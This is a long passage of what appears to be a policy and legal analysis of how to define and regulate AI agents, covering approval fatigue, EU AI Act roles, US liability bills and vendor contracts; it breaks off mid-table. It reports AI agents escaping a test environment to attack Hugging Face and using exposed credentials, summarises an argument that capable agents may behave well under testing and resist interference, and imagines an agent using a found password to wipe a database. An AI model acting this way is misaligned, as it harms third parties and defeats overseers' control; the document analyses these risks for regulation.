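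The draft makes two mistakes. It wrongly includes the spam filter, because the filter contains a trained model whose output determines where a message goes, and the mailbox is outside the filter. It also wrongly omits the coding agent with approvals on. These error counts depend partly on which systems the duty should cover. Someone worried about market crashes might want it to cover the trading program, which would give the draft a second omission and E-SIGN one fewer wrong inclusion.

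### Choosing N

The draft does not specify where a "row" of actions begins and ends, so the table below counts changes within one task, from the message or instruction that starts the software until it stops. The numbers of changes are assumptions. For example, the refund bot makes three when it pays the customer, updates the order and sends an email. The other five systems fail (a) or (b), so they stay outside the definition whatever N is.

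| System | Unapproved changes in one task | N = 0 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 1 | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Refund bot | 3 | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Coding agent, approvals on | 0 | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Coding agent, approvals off | Several hundred | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Five agents making 8 changes each | 40 in total | Agent | Agent | Not an agent |
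| **Wrong inclusions** | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Omissions** | | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Raising N to 10 excludes the spam filter but also the refund bot, which is a poor result because the refund bot handles money. Raising it to 100 also excludes the group of agents. The number of actions is a poor measure of their size. At N = 10, the bookkeeping agent from the earlier example could send ten payments of £1,000 without approval and still fall outside the definition.

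A higher N is also easy to design around. At N = 10, a builder could have the agent ask for approval of every eleventh change. An agent making 100 changes would then need only nine approvals, and the other 91 changes would go ahead without approval. OpenClaw shows another way, which a builder might use by accident. By default, its scheduler starts the agent every 30 minutes to check for anything that needs attention. An agent that made three changes each time would make 144 a day but never more than three in one task. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely worked this way, partly because scheduled jobs often failed to run, but the draft definition depends on what software *can* do.

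A legislature could close that gap by counting across tasks until a person next approves something. The spam filter, which sorts thousands of messages without asking anyone, would then count as an agent even at N = 100, and so would the refund bot. The meaning of "in a row" can therefore matter more than the value of N.

The count is harder still for real products. By default, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for approval for some actions but can edit files in the user's working folder and run routine commands there without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. In it, 9,280 actions stayed within the permitted boundary and 720 would have needed a person's approval, so there were about 13 actions that needed no approval for every one that did. Whether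 Codex exceeds a threshold of 10 depends on how many of those 13 edited files and how many only read them.

Of the three choices, 0 is the best because it wrongly omits the fewest systems. It wrongly includes only the spam filter, which is easier to exclude by changing (b).

### Approvals that nobody reads

Even at N = 0, an approval counts as oversight under the draft, regardless of what the person paid attention to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands were probably safe.

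Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of a person. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. This gap is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also knew that they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, which may have made them less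 careful.

The experiment suggests that approvals are a poor reason to exempt a product, which is a problem for part (c). The draft counts Claude Code as an agent in auto mode, because no person approves the actions, but not in Manual mode, where people may well catch fewer dangerous actions. A drafter could require "meaningful" approval, but an inspector would then have to judge how closely someone had read an approval prompt.

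### One agent split into several

The group of agents counted as an agent at N = 10 only because the table added its members' actions together. If the law assessed each member separately, each would make eight changes and none would count. A builder could then avoid the definition by splitting a single agent that makes 40 changes into five, without making anything safer.

Splitting may even increase the risk. Safin and Balta explain that delegating a task to a sub-agent makes the whole system more autonomous when the sub-agent replaces a person. Mistakes also become harder to trace. The draft would then exempt a system just when its builder removed someone from the process.

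Setting N = 0 prevents this kind of splitting, but an agent can still be split by function. Suppose one program contains a model and outputs payment instructions but cannot make payments, and a second program has no model and makes whatever payments the instructions specify. The first program fails (b) and the second fails (a), although together they do what the bookkeeping agent does.

The remedy is to treat programs as one system when a model's output in one determines an action in another. Agents in the OpenClaw study exchanged messages and email, and without a limit, this rule would make an agent that answered a stranger's agent part of the stranger's system. A drafter could limit the rule to programs that the same person or company controls, but that would leave a gap when agents with different owners cause harm together.

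### Software that becomes an agent when a setting changes

A user of Claude Code can switch from Manual to auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab, without being asked to confirm. If the legal definition depends only on the current setting, the software can become an agent and stop being one several times in an hour. But a builder can get around a definition based only on the setting at delivery by shipping the product with approvals on and letting users turn them off.

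The vendor can also change the default setting. Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files unless the user chose otherwise. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Later versions use it for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except for some organisations that handle health data. Under the draft definition, a customer who had changed no settings would have gone from using ordinary software to using an agent.

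The displayed setting may not show what the software will do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI. An inspector might therefore see that Manual mode was on even though the agent could run these programs without asking for approval.

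A definition based on what the software can do under any of the settings supplied with it would avoid most of these problems. An organisation could still take its copy outside the definition, but only by locking all the relevant settings. For example, Anthropic lets administrators disable auto mode in Claude Code, but disabling only that mode leaves another in which Claude Code edits files without asking.

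### A revised draft

The tests lead back to the earlier starting definition, which relied on a list of risky permissions and ignored approvals. They also support two additions, one for settings that a user can change and one for combined programs. The revised draft might read as follows:

> An AI agent is a system in which a trained model's output selects actions while the system runs, and which can carry out at least one listed action under any setting supplied to its user. Programs count as one system if the same person or company controls them and a model's output in one determines an action in another.

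Besides payments, deletions and messages to strangers, the list could include overwriting data and running commands outside a sealed environment. The definition no longer includes part (c) or its N.

The revised draft gives the desired answer in all ten cases. It excludes the spam filter because moving a message to another folder is not on the list. Requiring that the model receive the result of one action before selecting the next would also exclude the filter, but a builder could then escape the law with a system that still pays out money. The builder could put the customer's order details into a single request and have the model output only "refund" or "no refund".

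A builder should be able to avoid the duty by redesigning a system to remove the danger that justifies it. Safin and Balta describe "write staging", in which an agent creates a provisional record that has no effect until someone commits it. If the bookkeeping software could only draft payments, and held no credential for releasing them, it could no longer make a payment. The bookkeeper might still release drafts without reading them, but a fault or a changed setting could not send the money.

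A perfect score on the ten cases is weak evidence that the definition works, because the same cases shaped the revision. Two new cases are harder to settle. In the first, a bank uses a trained model to detect fraud and freeze cards automatically. Whether that system is an agent would depend on whether the list included freezing an account, and a legislature might prefer to leave the matter to banking law. In the second, a fixed script uses a model every Friday to identify overdue invoices and then pays them. A programmer chose the steps, but the model's output determines who receives the money. Adding "or the target or amount of an action" to the definition would cover the script. It would also cover a shop's stock system that uses a model to decide how many tins of paint to order, if placing an order counted as a payment.

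The revised draft also misses harm that involves no listed action, such as when a chatbot leaks private details through its search terms. Adding reading and searching to the list would cover that example, but it would also cover most modern chatbots.

### What "workable" can mean

The revised draft is workable for finished systems because the facts it depends on can be found in the product, its settings and its credentials. Some cases remain doubtful, as they do under most statutes, but a builder can usually tell before launch whether a system counts as an agent, and cannot change that merely by splitting the program into parts.

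Components are different because the facts that decide whether they meet the definition don't exist until a user sets them up. OpenClaw has no model until a user connects one, and no fixed set of permissions. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted control of the command line on isolated machines, but they note that a user could instead grant read-only access to a calendar. OpenClaw's publishers cannot know which a user will choose. Some agents in the study ran on Claude Opus, a model that Anthropic sells access to, and others on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, so the user's choice also determined whether there was a model provider.

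A bare API has the same problem, because the requests do not show whether the model is connected to a real bank or a dummy one. The revised draft correctly treats the API as a component, not an agent, but a regulator cannot use that classification to decide what the API's seller should do. If the definition included anything that could become part of an agent, it would cover nearly every capable language model, including those that customers use only for chatbots.

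The definition can apply directly to a model provider that also runs the scaffold and the tools, because that provider sells something close to a finished system. A duty on a provider that sells only model access needs a different trigger, based on what the provider can observe or control, such as who the customer is and what the requests contain.

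## Regulating the building of agents and dividing the duties

Even a good definition of an agent covers only finished systems, and several parties may have helped to build one. For example, a company trains the model, a programmer writes the scaffold, and a customer supplies the password to a bank account. A legislature can restrict any of these acts without restricting the others. It also has to decide who pays for any damage the agent does.

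### Five acts of construction

| Act | Who usually does it | What a regulator could see | What a rule could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model for long tasks | Model provider | The size of the training run; its purpose only from the provider's records | Testing and incident reports; for the most capable models, a licence or a ban |
| Writing a scaffold | Anyone who can program | Nothing, unless the author publishes or sells it | Documentation of products on sale |
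| Connecting tools | Agent builder | Code and settings, on inspection | Testing, and a dated list of tools |
| Granting credentials | Deployer, with the bank or other service that issues them | The issuer's records | Spending limits and expiry dates; a licence for the riskiest access |
| Removing approval steps | Builder, deployer or user; sometimes the provider, by changing a default | Settings and logs, if someone keeps them | A record of who removed each step; a ban for a few listed actions |

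A law could also make people liable for doing any of the five carelessly.

Training is the easiest act to detect, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs and the data centres they need are hard to hide. It is much harder to see what a company is training a model to do, and training it to write long programs probably makes it better at other long tasks too. Existing rules therefore concentrate on testing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects providers of the most capable models to test them inside scaffolds with tools. These providers must always assess four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, and must restrict or withhold a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The code is voluntary, but a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the AI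 Act.

California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act place their heavier duties on large developers, so regulators don't have to classify each model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this approach may miss a highly capable agent from a smaller company.

Requiring a licence to write a scaffold would be a poor rule. A regulator cannot watch people write a hundred lines of code at home, and it would apply to students doing a common first exercise in AI engineering. A law could reasonably require a company that sells a scaffold to document it, including any setting that turns approvals off.

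Tests make more sense once the builder has connected tools, because the tools determine much of what can go wrong. The firm that sells the bookkeeping agent could run it against a dummy bank with 1,000 invoices, 20 of them forged, and count how many forgeries it pays. The firm would need to repeat the test after adding a tool, and a list of when each tool was added would help an inspector check that it had done so.

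Credentials offer a regulator the most control, because the deployer cannot grant them alone. The furniture shop's bank has to accept the agent's key, and it could issue one that allows payments only to known suppliers, up to £1,000 at a time, and expires after 30 days. But an agent may also use credentials that nobody gave it, which limits on issued keys would not prevent. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a review by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists the use of exposed credentials among the things OpenAI's agents did to other organisations' systems this year.

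Removing approval steps is the hardest act to attribute, since the person responsible may be a user who changed one setting. Model providers have begun to make their own rules about it. Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact decisions and applies to API customers, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). In fields such as health, law and finance, the person overseeing the model must have the authority to review and change its recommendations (Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*). Anthropic would struggle to enforce this against a builder who runs the scaffold.

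A law that required approval of every action would also be unrealistic. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing in September that agents often work too fast for detailed human supervision (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A better rule would require approval for a short list of serious actions and a record of anyone who turned off the approval requirement.

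### Two proposed bans

Some researchers think testing and records are inadequate for the most capable agents. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, argues that governments should not allow anyone to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", meaning systems designed to prefer the plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Its main concern is reinforcement learning, which trains a system to take the actions that earn the most reward.

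Cohen and colleagues argue that because people can withhold the reward, a system that plans far enough ahead might find that the most reliable way to secure it is to stop people from interfering. A safety test may not reveal this, because a capable system could recognise the test and behave well until it had more freedom. Giving it a realistic chance to misbehave during the test would itself be dangerous. If no safe test can show that such a system is harmless, a licence based on testing has little value, so Cohen and colleagues would prohibit these systems and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

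A later incident strengthened the argument about testing. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls "a purportedly isolated testing environment" and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. The incident shows that a test can cause the harm it is meant to detect. It doesn't show that the agents were pursuing a long-term plan to keep control of their reward. Dickinson Wright quotes OpenAI's explanation that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

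The proposal's weakness is its threshold, because "sufficiently capable" needs a measurement and METR's time horizons are too uncertain to supply one. An inspector could more easily check how a company trained its model, for instance the length of the tasks over which it calculated rewards. But this test would miss agents whose scaffold keeps the model working on a goal for much longer than any task in its training. The ban is therefore most convincing as a limit on the few companies that train the largest models, and would do little about agents that others build from models already on sale.

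Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would draw the line elsewhere. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, written at Hugging Face more than a year before the attack, they describe a range of systems, from programs whose next step doesn't depend on a model's output to fully autonomous agents that write and run their own code without predefined limits. They mainly argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. As a warning, they cite the events of 1980, when American warning systems falsely reported Soviet missiles and people cross-checked the reports before acting.

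The claim is plausible as a general tendency, but creating and running new code is a poor criterion for a ban. Coding agents do this routinely, many of them in a sealed folder where mistakes do little harm, while the bookkeeping agent writes no code and can still pay a forger. Much would also depend on what counts as a predefined limit, because a builder could argue that almost any restriction meant the agent was no longer fully autonomous.

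An Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe suggests that limited permissions can contain a very autonomous agent. Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. It had considerable freedom, but the harm was limited because it controlled only a vending business. The same freedom with a hospital's purchasing account would have been far more dangerous, yet a ban based on autonomy alone would treat the two cases alike.

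### Building something that is not an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI" as a technical alternative to agents. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Neither part is trained to pursue goals in the world. People could use the system for research or as a check on other AI.

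The system would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. Suppose the bookkeeping agent is about to pay a new account, and the system estimates a 3% chance that the invoice is forged. If the shop had set a limit of 1%, the system would block the payment.

If this worked, it would weaken a common argument against banning advanced agents, that society would lose the scientific benefits of advanced AI. But the paper sets out a research plan, so a legislature can't yet require companies to use the system. The system also wouldn't prevent people from building agents. A programmer could ask it which action was most likely to get an invoice paid, have a scaffold carry out the answer, then report the result and ask again. The combined system would act towards a goal even though the model had none of its own.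 A law that favoured non-agentic models would therefore still need rules about tools and credentials.

### Sorting tasks by risk

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, accept that people will build agents and propose controls on what the agents do. They want regulators to pay more attention to the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates models, tools and other agents. For EU contract law, they propose a "traffic light" system in which the authorisation a task needs depends on its risk. They would add a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

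In the bookkeeping example, searching for an invoice might be green, so the agent could do it alone. Paying £640 might be amber and need the bookkeeper's approval. Taking out a loan in the shop's name might be red, and a legislature could add an act such as signing the company's annual accounts to the list.

This approach fits the way people build agents better than a ban does, because the same agent may do both harmless and dangerous tasks. It also gives the bank or public office dealing with the agent a clear role, since it could refuse a listed act unless a person performs it. Amber tasks are the weak point because, as Anthropic's experiment with testers suggested, people often approve dangerous actions. A spending limit for amber tasks would still work if the bookkeeper approved them without reading.

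### Code as speech

A rule against publishing scaffolds would face a constitutional objection in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Publishing a scaffold for others to read and improve is a good example of that exchange. The government would also struggle to show that a ban achieved much, since anyone could write a similar program in an afternoon and thousands of people may already have copies of the original.

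The protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A narrow law against scaffolds designed for breaking into computers might survive for the same reason, but a ban on all scaffolds probably would not, because the same loop can be used in a bookkeeping product or a student's homework.

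Lawmakers can avoid most of this difficulty by regulating what people do with the code. Publishing OpenClaw could remain legal, while a company that connected it to customers' bank accounts would have to keep records and limit spending. Giving a program access to a bank account doesn't express an idea. It also happens again with each new customer, so the law can apply each time, and the number of copies of the code matters less.

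This answer is convincing for harm done through an account somebody authorised. It is weaker when an agent breaks in with a stolen password, or when an anonymous person runs a scaffold with an open-weight model at home. Penalties for the damage would still apply, but the authorities would first have to find the person responsible.

### How the EU assigns duties

The AI Act gives people duties according to their role, rather than regulating each of the five acts separately. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, which may have different providers.

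| Role in the Act | In the bookkeeping example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that sells access to the model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; if the model has systemic risk, also assess and reduce that risk |
| Provider of an AI system | The software firm | If the system is high-risk: manage risks, enable logging and human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
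| Deployer | The furniture shop | If the system is high-risk: follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee it and keep its logs |

The software firm is a provider from the start because it develops the agent and sells it under its own name. Most of the heavy duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent that only pays invoices is not high-risk. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system.

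A deployer can become a provider by changing what a system is for. If the shop used the bookkeeping agent to decide which individual customers deserved credit, the agent would become high-risk and the shop would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would then have to help, which under an amendment the EU adopted in June 2026 includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. But the original provider does not have these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its product for high-risk use. A sentence in the instructions could therefore leave the shop responsible for all the provider's duties without much of the information it needs to meet them.

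A disclaimer is less useful to the maker of a general-purpose agent. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. If those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough. This is sensible, because a company could otherwise advertise an agent as able to do anything and avoid the law by disclaiming the uses it covers.

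As a rough test, Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a builder who retrains a model as its provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Almost no small firm would reach that level. A small firm can therefore connect a powerful model to dangerous tools without becoming responsible for the model itself.

### The problem of many hands

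Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division of roles leaves a "many-hands problem", in which no single party has enough knowledge or control to manage the risk. In the bookkeeping example, the model provider knows how the model has failed in tests but not what the firm's tools actually do, beyond what their descriptions say. The firm knows the tools but cannot examine the model. The shop would recognise a strange invoice from its timber supplier but cannot change the model or the scaffold.

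The Act relies on documents to fill these gaps, with model providers informing system providers, who then inform deployers. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this information will be timely or detailed enough, since some risks arise only when somebody combines a particular model, scaffold and set of tools. They also argue that deployers need technical means to monitor and override an agent. Without these, the shop could be legally required to oversee an agent it cannot stop.

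The Act leaves a larger gap in its coverage of toolmakers. Suppose an agent reads invoices through another company's scanning service, and the service misreads an account number. The service's maker is neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act mostly leaves the matter to contracts. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for such contracts. The problem is worse when agents deal with other companies' agents, because the information needed to explain a failure may be spread among firms that have no contract with one another.

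As a first step, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already report. This could reveal a fault that affects many products. But it would add to the work of a small office. The AI Office had about 125 staff in six units in late 2025. By comparison, METR employs 30 people mainly to study the risks of agents built on the most advanced models.

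The law can still hold each party responsible for the acts it controls, and each controls at least one of the five. The provider can report what its model did in tests, the firm can restrict the tools, and the shop can refuse to hand over a credential with no spending limit. In the difficult cases, everyone does this reasonably well and the combination still fails, so the law also needs a rule about who pays.

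### What agency law contributes

Lawyers have long dealt with people who act for others, and Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* applies the law and economics of that relationship to AI. The person who delegates a task, the principal, usually knows less than the agent about how the work is going. The instructions never cover every situation, so the agent needs discretion, which it may use against the principal's interests. The agent may also pass the work to someone the principal didn't choose. All these problems arise with the bookkeeping agent, particularly if it can hand tasks to sub-agents.

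Kolt finds the usual ways of controlling employees less useful for software. An employer can offer a bonus, watch the work, and dismiss or sue an employee who cheats. A program does not respond to a bonus or the threat of a lawsuit as a person does, and it may act too fast for anyone to watch. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and settle who is liable for them. He also wants agents to serve people besides their users.

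Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would put part of this thinking into law. It would require agents to act transparently and in the user's best interest, according to a summary of the draft from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). A duty of loyalty to the user does not necessarily protect anyone else, because an agent might serve its user by breaking into a supplier's website to find a cheaper price.

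For outsiders, a simpler rule in American law may matter more. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the subject, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, much as UETA's drafters did. Dickinson Wright concludes that a company therefore cannot excuse itself by claiming that its software acted on its own. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar view in a white paper from Stanford's CodeX centre, that autonomy by itself should not create a gap in responsibility. This leaves open whether the bookkeeping agent is the instrument of the shop, the software firm or both.

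### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American hacking law, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue. But Dickinson Wright explains that intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know its agent was breaking into anything.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, the bill would have three main effects:

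- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The federal and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

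The phrase "had reason to know" matters because, if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing its agent for hacking ability. "Reasonable safeguards" is vaguer, but courts have long decided what is reasonable in negligence cases.

Recklessness is a harder question, because it normally means that someone knew of a risk and ignored it. In MeriTalk's account of the operator's offence, the agent acts recklessly, so a court would have to decide what that means for software. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley himself wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which avoids the problem by applying the term to people. The final wording should follow his version, because a jury can judge whether a person ignored a warning.

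MeriTalk's account doesn't define an AI agent, and much would depend on the definition. A broad one would do less harm here than in a licensing law, because software that never hacks anything, such as a spam filter, would create no liability. The boundary between "operator" and "developer" could cause more trouble, because a company could fall into either category or both. The software firm develops the bookkeeping product and runs it on its own server, while the model provider develops the part most likely to contain the hacking ability.

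The bill's prospects are uncertain. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, that the senators had introduced it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still wrote of what would happen "if it passes", and noted that no federal statute covered liability for AI agents. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. A Senate hearing on rogue agents, held the day before the bill's announcement, ended without agreement on next steps.

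Hawley also sponsors a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Senator Dick Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims when the systems cause harm (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Unlike Hawley's bill with Murphy, as described, it could cover harm that involves no hacking, such as a payment to a forger.

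### Contracts that shift the risk to customers

Legislators are discussing making AI companies liable, but the companies' contracts often place responsibility on their customers. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes an API customer responsible for all activities under its account, including those of people who use the customer's own application. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all "Actions" that its services take on their behalf.

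Meta's new commercial terms, due to take effect on 30 October 2026, go further by making business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Separate terms for Meta's business agents require customers to cover Meta's losses and legal fees if someone makes a claim over a customer's use of an agent. If an agent on WhatsApp misstates a shop's refund policy, the shop might have to compensate its customer and also pay for Meta's defence.

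Smaller vendors have similar clauses. Sanity's *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026) makes subscribers solely responsible for everything they do in reliance on the AI's output. OpenAI's terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub contain a waiver of claims. After Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reported lawyers' objections, OpenAI narrowed the waiver on 18 November to claims arising from a business's own agent. However, the law firm Lathrop GPM reviewed the terms of several agent platforms and found that few addressed the particular risks of agents (*What Are Agentic AI Systems?*).

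Model providers have a reasonable argument for shifting some liability to their customers. A provider cannot check how a customer's tools work, and it would have to charge far more if it insured every use. But the customer cannot inspect the model, so a clause that makes the customer liable for every error also makes it pay for faults that only the provider could have found, and gives the provider less reason to fix them.

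These contracts bind only the parties. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, warns that such clauses "do not bind consumers or regulators" and that courts may examine who controlled the agent in practice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a seller also can't use its terms to escape UETA's rule on correcting errors. A clause can therefore determine which company ultimately pays, but it can't stop an injured outsider from suing.

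### An entity for autonomous agents

A proposal in Delaware would instead create a legal entity for autonomous agents. Its practical advantage is that an outsider harmed by an agent would have a named defendant and would not need to work out whether the builder, the deployer or the model provider was at fault.

The danger is that the defendant might own nothing. A legal entity normally protects the people behind it from its debts, so a firm could place a risky agent in an entity with $10,000 in its account and lose no more than that. The firm would in effect regain the excuse that California has abolished, that the AI did the harm by itself. Such an entity would be acceptable only if the law required it to carry enough insurance to cover likely damage and let courts pursue a careless builder or owner. The insurance would then provide most of the protection, and a legislature could require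 it without creating an entity.

### A small firm and a damaged database

Suppose the software firm has six employees and gives its agent a tool that runs code, so that the agent can collect invoices from suppliers' websites. The agent fails to log in to the timber supplier's site. It then finds an administrator's password in a file that the supplier had left exposed, logs in with it, and runs a command that wipes the order database. The supplier loses €500,000 or $500,000, depending on where it is based.

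| Party | EU AI Act | Hawley–Murphy bill, as described | Typical contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Possible fine if it failed to assess a systemic risk | Liable if it counts as a developer and lacked reasonable safeguards | Owes the firm little or nothing |
| Software firm | No high-risk duties | Probably liable as a developer, and perhaps as an operator | Responsible for what happens under its API account |
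| Furniture shop | No high-risk duties | Liable only if it counts as an operator and was reckless | Depends on what it agreed with the firm |
| Timber supplier | Cannot sue under the Act | Could benefit from the developer's civil liability | Not a party, so not bound |

In the EU, the AI Act would do little for the supplier, because the agent is not high-risk. If the model has systemic risk, the AI Office could investigate whether its provider had properly assessed the danger of cyberattacks, but any fine would not go to the supplier. The Act gives individuals and companies no right to sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only natural persons can claim under it, and they cannot claim for data used professionally. The supplier would have to rely on national law and would usually need to prove that somebody was at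 fault.

In the United States today, the supplier would probably struggle to win under the hacking statute, because the firm never intended the break-in. The supplier could claim negligence instead. If restricting the code tool to invoice pages would have cost the firm $100, and the chance of such an accident was one in a thousand, the expected loss was $500 and the firm should have restricted the tool. But some states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the firm might argue that wiping data damaged no property.

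The Hawley–Murphy bill would give the supplier a stronger case against the firm. After the attack on Hugging Face, a builder who connects a capable model to a tool that runs code has reason to know that the resulting agent might hack something. The model provider would know even more if it had tested the model's hacking ability. The provider would argue that its safeguards were reasonable, perhaps because the model refuses open requests to break into computers, and could add that the firm chose the tool.

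Criminal liability seems harsh for six people who forgot to restrict a tool, and it might lead careful small builders to leave the market while careless ones took the risk. It would also depend heavily on whether the supplier had given the agent a valid login. If it had, and the agent had deleted the database by mistake, the loss would be the same, but there might be no hacking offence.

Contracts would then affect who finally pays. If the supplier sued the model provider and won, the provider might claim the money back from the firm under an indemnity like Meta's. A firm of six people may not have $500,000, in which case the provider would bear the loss despite the indemnity. If the supplier sued only the firm, the firm's bankruptcy would leave the supplier with most of the loss.

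The fairest division would make the firm liable to the supplier first, because the firm connected the tool and could easily have restricted it. The provider should contribute if it knew that its model tended to use passwords it found and had not warned its customers. For the supplier, compulsory insurance would matter more than the exact shares, since it cannot collect damages from a defendant with no money.

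Compensation would not stop the agent from doing the same thing to another supplier the next night. Gardhouse and colleagues note that EU authorities can, in some circumstances, ask third parties to restrict access to the API through which people reach an AI system. The model provider could also suspend the firm's account. That would stop the agent within minutes, but it would interrupt bookkeeping for every other shop that uses the product.

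## Deciding who may use an agent-ready API

Suspending the software firm's account would come too late to save the timber supplier's database. A model provider can also act earlier, by deciding which customers may use its API and which capabilities each may use. To decide this, the provider needs to know only who the customer is and roughly what they want the model for.

### A few companies behind most agents

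Controlling access to model APIs is useful only if agents have few alternative models to use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so rules for those three companies would have affected most of these products. Staufer and colleagues add that this concentration could simplify safety testing, because evaluators can focus on a few models.

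"Nearly all" may be a slight overstatement, since five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China, and the index reports that Chinese developers run their own models. A bigger limitation is how the agents were selected, which makes the index good evidence about popular agents but weak evidence about the ones a regulator might fear most. An agent had to be public, general-purpose and usable without engineering skills, and it needed either a large following or a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. These criteria would exclude both the bookkeeping agent and a private program for breaking into computers.

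Relying on so few companies also creates what Staufer and colleagues call single points of failure. A price rise, an outage or a fall in one model's safety can affect many products at once. HubSpot's agents, for example, run only on OpenAI's models, so they would stop working if OpenAI refused to serve HubSpot. But nine of the 30 agents let users choose among providers. The builder of such an agent could switch providers if one refused to serve it, so voluntary checks are only as strict as those of the most lenient provider. This is the best argument for a common legal minimum.

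### Six places to check a customer

A provider can check or restrict a customer at six points, in roughly this order.

| Step | What it can stop | Cost to an honest customer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Anonymous accounts, and banned customers who return under a new name | Documents and delay; exclusion if the check goes wrong | The provider, sometimes through a verification company |
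| Statement of use | Uses that the customer doesn't know are forbidden | Time, and disclosure of business plans | The provider, relying on the customer's word |
| Review before launch | Products with visible faults | A delayed launch, and another delay after each major change | The provider's reviewers |
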